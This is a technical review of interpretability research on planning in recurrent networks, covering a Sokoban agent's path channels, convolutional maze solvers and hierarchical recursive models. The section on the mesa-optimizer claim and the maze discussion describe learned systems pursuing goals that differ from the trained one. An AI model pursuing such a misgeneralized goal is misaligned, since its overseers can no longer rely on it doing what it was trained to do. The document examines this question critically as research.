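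To check their labels, the researchers erased the information that a set of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board and the remaining channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To account for the difference in group size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter much more than an equal number of other channels, though the 10.5% drop shows that the others also hold useful information.

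The groups are less distinct than these figures suggest. A simple model based on the board and the agent's future moves had a correlation of 66% with the activations of the box channels, 48% with those of the combined channels and 40% with those of the unlabeled channels. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these correlations as lower bounds, because the model cannot represent plans that are still forming or that the network later rejects. Even so, the labels of half the path channels fit rather loosely.

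Next, they edited the channels directly to make the agent take a different action, on 10,000 moves.

| Activations edited | Agent took the new action |
| --- | --- |
| Next-action channels, whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| 2024 box probe, best case | 82.5% |
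| 2024 agent probe, best case | 20.7% |

The first two rows concern the last stage before the output, so they provide little evidence about planning. The box channels do only slightly better than the old box probe, and the margins of error overlap. The agent channels show a large improvement, which supports the argument that probes pick up activations that merely accompany the plan. The agent channels would probably score higher if the test had excluded moves on which the agent was pushing a box, because these channels have no effect on those moves.

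### How a route starts, grows and shrinks

With the plan in individual channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could look at the weights between those channels and ask what they do to a route. Their account reduces to a simple update rule. Let P_d(x) be the activation for pushing a box in direction d from square x, and let x + d be the neighbouring square in that direction. On each update, P_d(x) changes by roughly

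S_d(x) + a · [P_d(x − d) + P_d(x + d)] + b · Σ [P_e(x − e) + P_e(x + d)] − k · Σ P_e(x),

where both sums run over the other directions e, and a, b and k are positive, with a larger than b. The real network spreads this over three layers, four sets of weights in each, and several channels per direction, and squashes the results into a fixed range. Many of the actual kernels are shifted or blurred versions of the ideal pattern.

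The term S_d(x) comes mainly from the picture of the board and starts the routes. The encoder is linear, so its weights combine into a single 9-by-9 filter for each channel. These filters activate a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target.

The terms with a and b are the *plan extension kernels*. If the plan contains a push to the right at one square, the a term extends the route forward and backward by adding the same push at the next and previous squares. The b term does the same around a corner. Because a is larger than b, routes tend to continue straight and turn only when something blocks them.

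The encoder and the channels that mark targets supply negative values at walls and beyond targets, which stop the plan from extending there.

The same kernels can also remove part of a route. They spread negative values as well as positive ones, so a negative value at a blocked end moves back along the path and weakens it one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues show this in a 20-by-20 level. A path growing back from the target reaches a fork and continues along the straight branch, which turns a corner and runs into a wall. The negative value at the wall spreads back along that branch and weakens it at the fork, so the other branch can grow until it meets the path coming from the box.

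When the researchers forced the activations at that wall to be positive, the bad branch survived and the plan went through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, using cases where part of a route had lost more than half its strength in one step next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Because they selected cases that already looked like pruning, these figures support the mechanism but don't measure how much of the agent's replanning depends on it.

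Finally, the k term makes each direction at a square subtract from the others, so a small lead grows until only one direction remains. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *winner-takes-all*. It operates only between short-term channels, so it doesn't affect plans for later pushes.

### Two equal routes

A level might have a wall between a box B and a target T, with open floor all around so that the agent can reach any side of the box.

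```
B  1  2
3  #  4
5  6  T
```

The box can reach the target by going right and then down through squares 1, 2 and 4, or down and then right through squares 3, 5 and 6. The encoder starts both routes from both ends, writing "right" and "down" at the box's square, B, "down" at 4 and "right" at 6. One round of extension forward from the box adds "right" at 1 and "down" at 3, while extension backward from the target adds "down" at 2 and "right" at 5. Both routes are now complete, and the turning kernels strengthen the joins at squares 2 and 5.

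The conflict is at B, where "right" and "down" are both active but the box can be pushed in only one direction. If "down" is slightly stronger, it subtracts more from "right" than "right" subtracts from it, and the gap widens with every update. As "right" weakens at B, the extension kernels spread the decrease to square 1 and then to square 2.

In the level that Taufeeque and colleagues recorded, the beginnings of both routes were visible by the second tick of the first time step. At the box, the network chose "down" over "right" on the last tick of the second time step. Neither direction was better on this board, but the network's weights reinforce "down" more strongly, which broke the tie.

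Normally, the shorter of two routes wins because it connects first. To test whether length itself matters, Taufeeque and colleagues inserted two partial routes into the network's state, one that would be 13 squares long when complete and one that would be 7. The longer route won when each lacked its last two squares, because it arrived with a stronger activation, but the shorter route won when the longer one lacked three squares and the shorter one still lacked two. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly and how soon each route connects, and length has no separate effect.

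The network then turns the chosen box route into a move. The agent's channels copy the route, shifted by one square because an agent pushing a box down stands above it, and use their own extension kernels to connect the agent to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the arrow at the agent's square.

### Larger boards and other networks

The account also suggests why the agent fails on very large boards. The agent solves the 20-by-20 level with the fork but fails on versions 30 or 40 squares wide, where the activations fade after 10 to 15 squares. Training on small boards never required a route's activations to stay strong over a longer distance. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the kernels that update the hidden state by a constant, and the agent solved the 40-by-40 version without retraining.

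The paper is inconsistent about the constant. The main text gives 1.4, but the appendix reports that 1.2 solved this level and zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25, and it shows the network with 1.4 stuck in a loop, with chaotic activations elsewhere. The successful edit strengthened all the hidden-state kernels, and strengthening only those of the path channels worked less well. The result confirms that fading was the problem, but it is an imprecise test of the extension kernels in particular.

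The structure does not seem to be specific to one training run. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, also had short-term and long-term path channels, extension kernels in both directions and, with some variation, competition between directions. An automatic procedure identified the channels in these networks. On the original network, its labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones (an F1 of 73.7% for the box and agent channels). The ablations and edits were done on the original network, so the comparison covers only the layout of the weights.

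In that network, the winner-takes-all pattern appeared within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps. Most of the benefit from thinking steps came later, taking up to 70 million training steps to develop. This order makes sense if the network needs competition between routes to use extra time well, but many other things improve during the same period.

Much of the agent's play remains unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent or an obstacle slightly can also change the plan for no apparent reason. Their analysis mostly ignores the memory c, because replacing part of it with its average lowered performance by only 21%. The same edit to the hidden output h caused total failure, but a 21% loss is still substantial.

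### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues likened the agent's algorithm to parallel bidirectional search. The algorithm is parallel and bidirectional, because the extension kernels lengthen routes from both ends and everywhere at once. Whether it is search depends on what happens when routes compete, which probes alone could not determine.

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the agent does not search, largely because they found neither simultaneous plans nor a value attached to each plan. Their evidence on both points now looks weak. The two routes in the later example competed during the first two steps of a level, but in 2024 they trained their probes on data that excluded the first five steps, because the plan was still forming. The probes also output only one direction per square, so they cannot show two directions competing at the same square.

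The search for a value had a similar limitation. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the network's own estimate of future reward for the whole level. A probe on a whole layer did this almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares the agent still had to visit, but probes on single squares did worse and showed no pattern that matched individual plans. In the later account, the strength of the path channels decides between routes, and a probe trained on expected reward would not necessarily detect it.

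Under the 2024 definition, the agent clearly forms several candidate plans for a single box's route and selects the strongest, but it is doubtful whether it evaluates their predicted outcomes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare path activations to a value function, which scores how good an action is in a given position, because positive values spread along the route from targets and negative values spread from obstacles. This evaluates whether a route is feasible. But a route's strength also depends on how straight it is, when it connected and a built-in preference for some directions, none of which is a prediction about the outcome.

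There is stronger evidence that the network contains part of a transition model, a representation of how each action changes the board. The extension kernels encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the negative values encode that a box cannot enter a wall. They do not encode the rule that the agent must be able to get behind a box to push it, although some of the revisions Bush and colleagues observed seem to depend on that rule.

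I would call this search over routes for individual boxes, with a crude form of evaluation. The pruning at a fork is especially hard to describe any other way, because the network pursues one branch, meets an obstacle and switches to the alternative. There is much less evidence that the network searches over complete solutions. The hard part of Sokoban is choosing which box goes to which target and in what order, and nobody has yet found the mechanism that makes those choices.

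### The mesa-optimizer claim

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the agent as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They describe a *mesa-optimizer*, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019, as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The concern is that the learned goal may differ from the one that training rewarded. As an example, Taufeeque and colleagues point out that training penalized the agent by 0.1 for every step, but the values in its path channels don't depend on a route's length.

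The agent fits this paraphrase if building and pruning routes counts as reasoning. But the paraphrase also covers the hypothetical dead-end filler from the first section, which reaches its goal through internal computation without ever comparing two plans. A stricter reading would require the network to represent an objective and use it to rank plans. The path channels come close to this for single routes, but they mix the objective with the mechanism that builds the route, and the ranking depends partly on timing and bias.

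The lack of a step cost is also weak evidence that the agent has a different goal. The agent usually takes the shorter route because shorter routes connect sooner, and it chose the longer one only after the researchers inserted two partly built routes into its state. A more convincing test would be to move the internal markers for the targets, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and check whether the agent plans and carries out a solution for the new positions.

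## Recurrent networks trained on small mazes and tested on large ones

Some recurrent networks take a picture of a maze and output a second picture that marks the route from start to goal, whereas the Sokoban agent learns from rewards and reveals its plan one move at a time. Researchers train the maze networks on small mazes, then test whether they can solve much larger ones when run for longer.

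### The task and the training data

The network has three parts. An encoder p turns the image x into a state with many numbers per pixel. A block of convolutional layers, r, updates this state m times in a row. An output stage h then gives each pixel a probability of lying on the route:

f(x; m) = h(r(… r(r(p(x))) …)), with r applied m times.

All the layers work at any image size, and r returns a state of the same shape as the one it receives, so experimenters can use a larger image and a larger m after training without changing any weights. Larger mazes need a larger m because convolutions pass information only between nearby pixels. Training adjusts the weights to make each pixel of the output match the finished solution. The training data contain no intermediate steps.

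Most of this work uses mazes that Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*. Their program starts with a grid of closed rooms. It moves at random from one room to an unvisited neighbour, opens the wall between them, and backs up when the current room has no unvisited neighbours. This leaves exactly one route between any two rooms. A 9-by-9 maze has 25 rooms in a 5-by-5 grid, and the squares between them are walls or openings. In the standard training set, the start is always a dead end.

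When trained and tested on mazes of the same size, a recurrent network was almost exactly as accurate as an ordinary network of equal depth with separate weights for every layer. The recurrent network used fewer weights because it repeated a block.

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) found that recurrent networks did better than ordinary networks on mazes larger than those they were trained on. They trained the networks on 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 and tested them on 10,000 of 13 by 13, counting an answer as correct only if every pixel was right. With 44 layers of computation, recurrent networks solved 29.7% of the larger mazes and ordinary networks solved 22.5%. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half, and running five more iterations at test time raised this to over 70%. Ordinary networks can't run extra iterations because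 they have no repeated layers.

The researchers also looked at a network's output after each iteration. In one example, the fourth output showed two routes leading away from an endpoint of the maze, and the seventh showed only the correct one. By the ninth, a few pixels had changed to wrong values.

### Overthinking

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) found that the accuracy of these networks collapses if they run for too long, a problem it called *overthinking*. The wrong pixels were an early sign of this problem. The original network receives the maze only once, in the encoder. After that, its only information about the walls is in its state, which each iteration can distort a little. Over hundreds of iterations, the distortions can destroy both the description of the maze and the partial solution.

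Their first remedy, *recall*, gives the block the original image at every iteration. If s_k is the state after k iterations, the update changes from s_k = r(s_{k−1}) to

s_k = r([s_{k−1}, x]),

where the brackets mean that the block receives the state and the image together.

The second remedy, the *progressive loss*, changes the training. For each batch of mazes, the program picks a random number n and runs the network for n iterations without using them to adjust the weights. It then treats the resulting state as a new starting point, runs a random number k of further iterations, and trains the network to have the solution at the end of those. The total n + k never exceeds m, which was 30. The full training error is

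L = (1 − α) · L_full + α · L_progressive,

where L_full is the error after an ordinary run of m iterations. The network can't rely on a step that works only on, say, the fifth iteration, because it doesn't know how many iterations have passed. It has to learn an update that improves a partial solution at any stage.

The table gives the best accuracy each kind of network reached at any number of iterations, after training on 9-by-9 mazes.

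| Network | 13 by 13 | 59 by 59 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network, no repetition | 38.2% | 0% |
| Recurrent | 85.6% | 0% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 86.1% | 0% |
| Recurrent with recall | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Recurrent with recall, progressive loss | 99.9% | 97.3% |

Adding recall takes the networks from complete failure to success on the large mazes. The progressive loss mainly makes that success more consistent. On 59-by-59 mazes, it reduced the variation in accuracy between training runs from about 15 percentage points to less than one. For mazes, it worked best with a weight α of only 0.01. These results exclude the roughly one in five networks with recall that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training mazes.

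With 2,000 iterations, the best networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 by 201. Another 20 had a single wrong pixel, and none had more than seven. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved maze of 801 by 801. The main text gives 20,000 iterations for this maze and the caption gives 10,000, but the number of layers in the caption fits 20,000.

They then ran networks for 50 iterations on a 13-by-13 maze and replaced each network's state with one from a different maze that it had already solved. Networks with recall and the progressive loss still solved the right maze every time, while networks without recall never did. The successful networks took about 29 iterations on average, compared with 22 in an undisturbed run. When the researchers moved one end of the maze two steps closer to the other, the networks with recall also corrected their answer within a few iterations. These networks evidently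 keep comparing their state with the image, rather than recognising the maze once and filling in a stored answer.

### Dead-end filling on a maze with a loop

A network that works on 201-by-201 mazes after training on 25 rooms seems to have learned an algorithm, but the tests above don't show which one. Knutson and colleagues took Bansal and colleagues' best published maze network, which they call DT-Net, and tested it on mazes that differ from the training set in ways other than size. On mazes with loops, its answers resembled those of dead-end filling, which repeatedly blocks cells with only one open neighbour.

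The maze below has one loop. S is the start, G is the goal, and each # is a wall.

```
#  B  C  D  G
S  A  #  J  #
#  E  F  H  #
#  X  #  #  #
#  Y  #  #  #
```

The short route goes through A, B, C and D and takes five moves. A longer route goes down from A, through E, F, H and J, then rejoins the short route at D and takes seven moves in total.

Dead-end filling first blocks Y, whose only open neighbour is X. X now has one open neighbour, E, so the algorithm blocks X too. E still has two open neighbours, A and F, and every other cell in the ring has at least two. The algorithm never blocks S or G, so it stops with ten cells open. The shortest route contains six of them, all but E, F, H and J.

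If F were a wall, the same rule would also block H, J and E, leaving only the short route. Breadth-first search finds the short route even when F is open. It reaches D through C after four moves, when the other branch has only reached H, and it reaches G on the fifth move.

### How closely DT-Net matches the algorithm

Knutson and colleagues added loops to ordinary mazes by opening each remaining wall between rooms with a fixed probability, which they call *percolation*. They counted an answer as correct only if it was a shortest route. DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly as the probability rose, and running it for more than 30 iterations didn't help. Like dead-end filling, it left the loops in its answers. These shared mistakes are the most informative part of the 98.8% agreement between the two methods on 143,000 mazes, because a large maze with loops has a vast number of possible wrong answers.

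When Bansal and colleagues gave networks of this design the finished state from another maze, the networks recovered. They could not have done so by only keeping a permanent list of blocked cells, because parts of the correct route would have been closed from the start. The match therefore does not mean that the network simply keeps such a list.

A slightly different rule would explain both results. For each opening between two cells, the network could keep recomputing whether only dead ends lie beyond it. The answer is yes if the next cell is neither the start nor the goal and all its other openings lead only to dead ends. Correct answers would then spread from the tips of the branches, the start and the goal, replacing the previous contents of the state. This rule also leaves loops in place. It is only one candidate, since neither experiment tested how the state represents dead ends.

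*NeuralSolver* (2024) provides some independent support from a recurrent maze solver that outputs the next move instead of the whole route. Pictures of how far the network's state is from its final value suggest that it works inwards from the dead ends, on many branches at once. Unlike outputs alone, these pictures show the order in which parts of the state settle, but they don't test whether the network needs those parts to choose its move.

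DT-Net differs from dead-end filling mainly when the start has more than one open neighbour. Such starts lowered its accuracy on loop-free 9-by-9 mazes from 100% to 72%. Failure was more likely with more open neighbours, but hardly more likely in larger mazes. Mistakes were often at the start or right next to it, which suggests that the network mishandles a local pattern that never occurred in training, while its pruning elsewhere mostly works. This can't be the whole explanation, because some answers were missing large parts of the route.

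### PI-Net

Knutson and colleagues ran the same tests on PI-Net, which Anil and colleagues published in 2022. It has the same number of weights as DT-Net, about 780,000, but doesn't simply repeat its block a chosen number of times. Instead, a numerical equation solver looks for a state u that the block leaves unchanged:

u = r(u, x).

During training, half of the runs started from random states and half from zero, to encourage the network to reach the same answer from any starting point.

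PI-Net solved nearly all the smaller mazes but did worse on those larger than 59 by 59, whereas DT-Net with 3,000 iterations solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 by 99. This comparison depends on the memory limit of PI-Net's solver. With a limit of 40 stored states, which seems to have been the original setting, PI-Net failed on every 49-by-49 maze, so Knutson and colleagues had to raise the limit to 1,000.

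PI-Net handled unusual starts better than DT-Net, with 94% accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes, but its agreement with dead-end filling was much lower. On large mazes and those with many loops, its answers typically looked like the output of dead-end filling with some segments missing. The comparison required every pixel to match, so these answers counted as disagreements, and the low figure doesn't rule out that PI-Net runs a rough version of the algorithm. But because exact agreement was low, the evidence that it does so is mostly visual resemblance.

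### Adding loops to the training data

If networks fail on loops because their training mazes had none, training on mazes with loops should help. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net on 9-by-9 mazes with various percolation probabilities. They did the same with a simpler implicit network, IT-Net, and with an ordinary 30-layer network.

A probability of only 1% greatly increased overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. A 9-by-9 maze has 16 walls that this procedure can open, so at 1% only about one training maze in seven contains a loop. Knutson and colleagues suggested that DT-Net switches to a different kind of algorithm, because so few examples changed its accuracy so sharply.

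But networks trained on mazes with more loops generalized less well to larger mazes. Their mistakes followed no clear pattern, and Knutson and colleagues could not match them to any algorithm. DT-Net trained on loop-free mazes still solved larger ones perfectly.

Part of this may be due to the test itself. At a probability of 1%, a 9-by-9 maze has 0.16 loops on average, while a 59-by-59 maze has more than eight, and each loop can make the answer wrong. Another possible reason is that a network trained on a 5-by-5 grid of rooms learns a way to compare routes around short loops that does not work for long ones. Dead-end filling needs only local information about which neighbours are open, which looks the same in a maze of any size. But finding the shorter way around a loop requires comparing the lengths of the two routes, which can be far longer in a large maze than any in training. Knutson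 and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Pruning without comparing routes

A network that carries out dead-end filling has learned much more than a set of familiar patterns, but it does not search, because it never compares candidate routes. Although the algorithm starts with every branch open and rejects some, it rejects a branch only because it is a dead end, not because another is better. In the maze with the ring, both routes reach the goal, so dead-end filling cannot choose between them. By contrast, when the Sokoban agent encounters two complete routes, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

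Schwarzschild and colleagues saw two routes in the fourth output. These routes are therefore poor evidence of search, because one may have been a dead end that the network hadn't finished filling.

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. The training mazes had no loops, and in such mazes "mark the shortest route" and "mark every cell that isn't part of a dead end" produce the same picture, so no amount of this data could favour the first rule over the second. The second rule is also simpler to carry out with local updates.

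The output format probably helps too. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) argues that mazes become easy for iterative methods when the output has the same layout as the input and the network makes a yes-or-no decision at each pixel. Leaving the right cells open would not be enough for a network that had to list the moves in order.

### Stability and later work

In most mazes DT-Net does not settle into a fixed state, although Bansal and colleagues believed that their networks do, because the changes between iterations became small. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for 3,400 iterations and examined the last 400. The state alternated between two points in 79 of 100 mazes of 9 by 9, and in at least 98 of 100 at sizes from 39 by 39 to 59 by 59. In a few cases it alternated between two closed loops of states. PI-Net always settled into a fixed state.

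Whether the network's state settled made no difference to accuracy. DT-Net solved mazes perfectly while its state kept alternating, and PI-Net failed on some mazes after its state had settled. The state contains far more numbers than the answer, and the output stage can turn two different states into the same picture. A program that waits for the state to stop changing might therefore never stop DT-Net.

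Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024), in *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, studied a more harmful instability. In networks with recall, they found that most layers of the repeated block could enlarge the state, so that it sometimes grew until the numbers overflowed. They redesigned the block so that, for any two states u and v,

‖r(u, x) − r(v, x)‖ ≤ K · ‖u − v‖, with K < 1.

Every iteration then brings any two states closer together, so the network always approaches the same final state from any starting point, though that state can still be wrong.

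K also has to be close to 1. At K = 0.99, at most 5% of a difference between two states remains after 300 iterations, so information from distant parts of a maze could fade before it arrives, much as routes fade in the Sokoban agent on large boards. On a simpler task with strings of bits, 28 of 30 redesigned networks were at least 90% accurate on strings 16 times as long as the training strings. Only two of 30 networks of the earlier design, with the same small number of channels, reached that accuracy. For the maze task, Bear and colleagues trained on 17 by 17 mazes because training on 9 by 9 mazes often produced trivial solutions that failed on larger ones. They tested on 33 by 33 mazes.

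Even the original design extends to larger mazes less reliably than its best results suggest. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) trained networks with recall on 9-by-9 mazes and tested them on 31-by-31 mazes. Accuracy averaged 73.9% with standard training, but one run solved nearly every maze while another, with the same design and training data, solved only about 48%. The progressive loss raised the average only to 75.0%, far below the 97.3% that Bansal and colleagues reported on much larger mazes. The two teams may have trained their networks differently, and Bansal and colleagues excluded runs that had not fully learned the training mazes.

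Tran and colleagues raised the average to 99.9% by adding a second network, a critic, during training. The critic sees the maze and a proposed solution, and learns to score slightly blurred versions of the correct solution higher than the first network's answers. The first network learns both to match the correct solution and to raise its score from the critic. Much of the gain may not require a critic, since a standard technique that makes the training targets less extreme reached 98.2% by itself. Each average appears to come from only two runs. The maze tests varied only in size, so the improvement doesn't show whether these networks can choose between two routes.

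## Hierarchical and tiny recursive models on 30 by 30 mazes

Convolutional maze solvers pass information between neighbouring pixels, so they need many iterations to solve a maze with a long route. A single transformer layer can carry information between any two cells. Two recent designs apply small transformers repeatedly to the whole grid. After training on only 1,000 examples, both solve many mazes with loops, where dead-end filling fails. Their designers describe the repeated updates as reasoning in the network's hidden state.

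### The two designs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network (HRM) with 27 million parameters and two four-layer transformers. One transformer updates a fast state z_L and the other a slow state z_H, each with 512 numbers per cell. If x is the encoded maze, one cycle consists of

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), twice

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once.

Two cycles make a *segment*, which amounts to 24 transformer layers. The network computes its answer from z_H at the end of each segment. It runs up to 16 segments, starting each new one from the final states of the last.

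Training compares the answer with the correct solution after every segment. Errors do not pass back into earlier segments, so each segment learns to improve whatever state it receives, much as in the progressive loss of Bansal and colleagues. Within a segment, training traces errors only through the last update of each transformer. This shortcut is justified if the states have settled by then, which Wang and colleagues assume. An extra output, the halting head, learns to predict whether the current answer is correct, which lets training move on to another maze early.

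Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, found that HRM's states were still changing when training assumed they had settled. The simpler Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) drops this assumption and uses a single two-layer transformer with 7 million parameters. It keeps a proposed answer y and a working state z. It updates z several times from the input x, y and z, then updates y from y and z. Training backpropagates through a full round of these updates, which raised accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau also interprets HRM's z_H as the current answer and z_L as working memory, and considers the hierarchy unnecessary.

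### Maze-Hard and its hidden rule

Wang and colleagues tested HRM on *Maze-Hard*, a set of 30-by-30 mazes whose shortest route is longer than 110 steps. The set has 1,000 mazes for training and 1,000 for testing. The table shows Jolicoeur-Martineau's reported scores, with baselines from Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Trained on Maze-Hard | Test mazes solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
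| TRM with attention | 7 million | yes | 85.3% |
| HRM | 27 million | yes | 74.5% |
| TRM without attention | 19 million | yes | 0% |
| Eight-layer transformer, run once | 27 million | yes | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1, o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7 | up to 671 billion, where known | no | 0% |

The HRM score is well below the "nearly perfect performance" on mazes that Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract. TRM without attention mixes information between cells using fixed weights. It did better than the attention version on Sudoku but solved no mazes, perhaps because the positions of the walls determine which cells need to exchange information. Jolicoeur-Martineau suggests instead that this version has too much capacity on large grids.

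The scores also depend on which shortest route a model gives. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) reports that a Maze-Hard maze can have between 10^4 and 10^10 equally short routes. Just 14 independent places where a route can pass an obstacle on either side give 2^14, or about 16,000, routes. The training label marks only one of the shortest routes. Wang and colleagues define any shortest route as correct, but later work compares the model's answer with the label.

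*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) shows how much consistent tie-breaking matters. The labels follow the tie-breaking rule of the program that generated them. TRM's code creates extra training examples by rotating and reflecting each maze together with its route, and the new routes break that rule. TRM reached 11.7% accuracy when trained with these examples and 84.6% without them. When the researchers recomputed each route with the original rule, accuracy rose to 94.5%. That figure is slightly inflated because they chose the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from during training) by its score on the test mazes.

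A network therefore has to learn to find the routes and, when several are equally good, to pick the same one as a particular program. If Wang and colleagues also scored the language models against the labels, we can learn little about those models from their scores of zero, because they had no examples showing which routes the program picks.

### How soon the route appears

Wang and colleagues decoded HRM's answer at intermediate steps. On a maze, the network appeared to explore several paths at once, remove blocked or inefficient ones, and then refine an outline of the solution. They present this as a preliminary observation and do not determine which algorithm the network uses. As with the convolutional solvers, these intermediate answers are poor evidence of search. The output stage labels each cell separately, so several branches may mean only that the network has not yet determined which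 cells belong to the route.

Three studies from 2026 found that these networks form the answer to a maze very early. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, report that when HRM finds the solution, it nearly always does so in the first few segments. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured how much the hidden states of HRM and TRM change from step to step. On mazes, the change was by far the largest at the first step, whereas on Sudoku it declined over several steps.

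Rodrigues and Kang (2026) give the clearest numbers in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, using the checkpoint that HRM's designers released. They counted a route as valid if it connected start and goal without branching or crossing a wall. The share of valid routes rose from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%.

The jump between the first two segments probably overstates how much the second one computes. A linear probe on the slow state classified cells as on or off the correct route with 98.2% accuracy after the first segment and 98.8% after the last. Labeling every cell "off the route" would be right for up to 88% of the cells in such a maze, so the probe is good but not perfect. A route of more than 110 cells becomes invalid if a single cell is missing. The first segment may therefore find most of the route, and the second may mainly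 repair gaps.

If the released HRM network solves about 74.5% of the mazes, as reported, then the valid-route figure implies that in nearly a fifth of them it draws an unbroken route from start to goal that is scored as wrong. Some of these routes must be too long, and others may be as short as the labeled route.

### What the later segments contribute

Rodrigues and Kang also edited the two states while the network ran. Normally, 92% to 93.5% of routes were valid, and the table shows the change from that level in percentage points.

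| Edit | Fast state z_L | Slow state z_H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set to zero at every step | −8.5 | −32.5 |
| Set to zero at the last step only | at most −4.5 | −38.5 |
| Replaced at one earlier step with the state from another maze | −43 to −56 | little effect |
| Replaced at the last step with the state from another maze | −43 to −56 | −26 |

The network still drew a valid route in about 61% of mazes when the slow state was erased at every step, so it evidently does not depend on a long chain of improvements stored in that state. Freezing either state from the second segment onward also made little difference.

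Setting the fast state, z_L, to zero at a single step did almost no harm, but replacing it with the fast state from another maze ruined about half of the routes. This suggests that z_L carries the route between segments, which does not fit Jolicoeur-Martineau's reading of z_L as working memory and z_H, the slow state, as the answer. That reading fits Sudoku well, where Rodrigues and Kang did the same experiment and the solution followed z_H.

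The best convolutional networks of Bansal and colleagues, which receive the maze at every iteration, recovered from this kind of swap. HRM also receives the maze at every fast update, but it lost 43 points when the swap came at step 4, even though eleven segments remained. Its later segments seem to preserve a route more than they check it against the walls.

Rodrigues and Kang had less success finding out what the states contain. Removing the directions that their probes had identified had about the same effect as removing random directions. They also trained sparse autoencoders, and deleting the 50 most active features lowered the share of valid routes by 3.0 points, compared with 3.4 for 50 random features. So nobody has found anything in HRM like the path channels of the Sokoban agent. Such features may exist but be hard to find this way, because the most active features are not necessarily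 the most important.

To test how far information travels, Miyanishi and Morimura added noise to the state at one cell and measured how much of the resulting change stayed within one step of that cell along the route. An even spread would give 2.6%. The share was 37.3% in HRM's slow state and 58.0% in TRM's answer state, so updates to the answer are mostly local. In TRM's working state it was 3.2%. This low share may mean that TRM communicates across the whole maze in its working state and then writes the result cell by cell into its answer, but Miyanishi and Morimura caution that it can also mean the noise was diluted until it hardly affected anything. The measurements cover 50 mazes and do not show what the network communicates.

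### "Guessing" on Sudoku and on mazes

Ren and Liu argue, mainly from Sudoku, that HRM guesses rather than reasons. Averaged over many puzzles, its error falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single hard puzzle, the error typically stays flat for many segments and then drops to zero almost at once, or never reaches zero. During the flat stretches, the network's state often stays near an attractor that corresponds to a wrong answer. Ren and Liu conclude that the network settles into the first stable state it reaches, right or wrong, and that further segments mainly give it more chances to reach the right one.

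If so, more varied attempts should help. Ren and Liu ran ten checkpoints from the same training run and took a majority vote among those whose halting head had signalled an answer. They also relabelled the digits of each Sudoku to create equivalent puzzles. These changes, together with some easier training puzzles, raised Sudoku accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9%. For mazes, they swapped the start and the goal instead of relabelling.

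| Method | Maze-Hard accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| HRM alone | 74.5% |
| Start and goal swapped | 76.7% |
| Ten checkpoints | 92.1% |
| Both | 93.3% |

These gains are weak evidence of guessing, because voting helps almost any set of classifiers that make different mistakes. The small effect of swapping the start and goal is hard to interpret, because the swap adds only one new version of each maze and the tie-breaking rule may select a different route in the opposite direction.

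The rest of the maze evidence fits the guessing account poorly. Ren and Liu themselves found that long flat stretches followed by sudden success hardly occur on mazes, and that wrong stable states exist but are rarer than on Sudoku. Most failures come from instability: the network keeps changing its state instead of holding a solution, much like the overthinking in convolutional maze solvers. A network that alternated between equally short routes would also look unstable if only one of them counted as correct. In that case, a vote among ten checkpoints could help by picking the most common route.

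Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining a solution step by step. For Sudoku, this differs less from the guessing account than it seems to. They show that average accuracy rises gradually over 16 segments, but the average would also rise gradually if each puzzle were solved suddenly at a different time. Their interventions do show that the slow state gains useful information along the way, since freezing it from the second segment onward lowered cell accuracy by 9.1 points. For mazes, they describe one large correction followed by small adjustments, which agrees with what Ren and Liu saw.

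### Why mazes converge so early

Even an early answer, after two segments, has passed through 48 transformer layers, six times as many as in the one-pass transformer that solved no mazes. That is too few to follow a route of more than 110 cells at one cell per layer, but attention allows faster methods. For example, if each round could join neighbouring stretches of route in pairs, stretches of one step would grow to 128 steps in seven rounds. It is unknown whether HRM does anything like this. Training a 48-layer transformer without repetition on the same mazes would separate the benefit of depth from the benefit of training after every segment.

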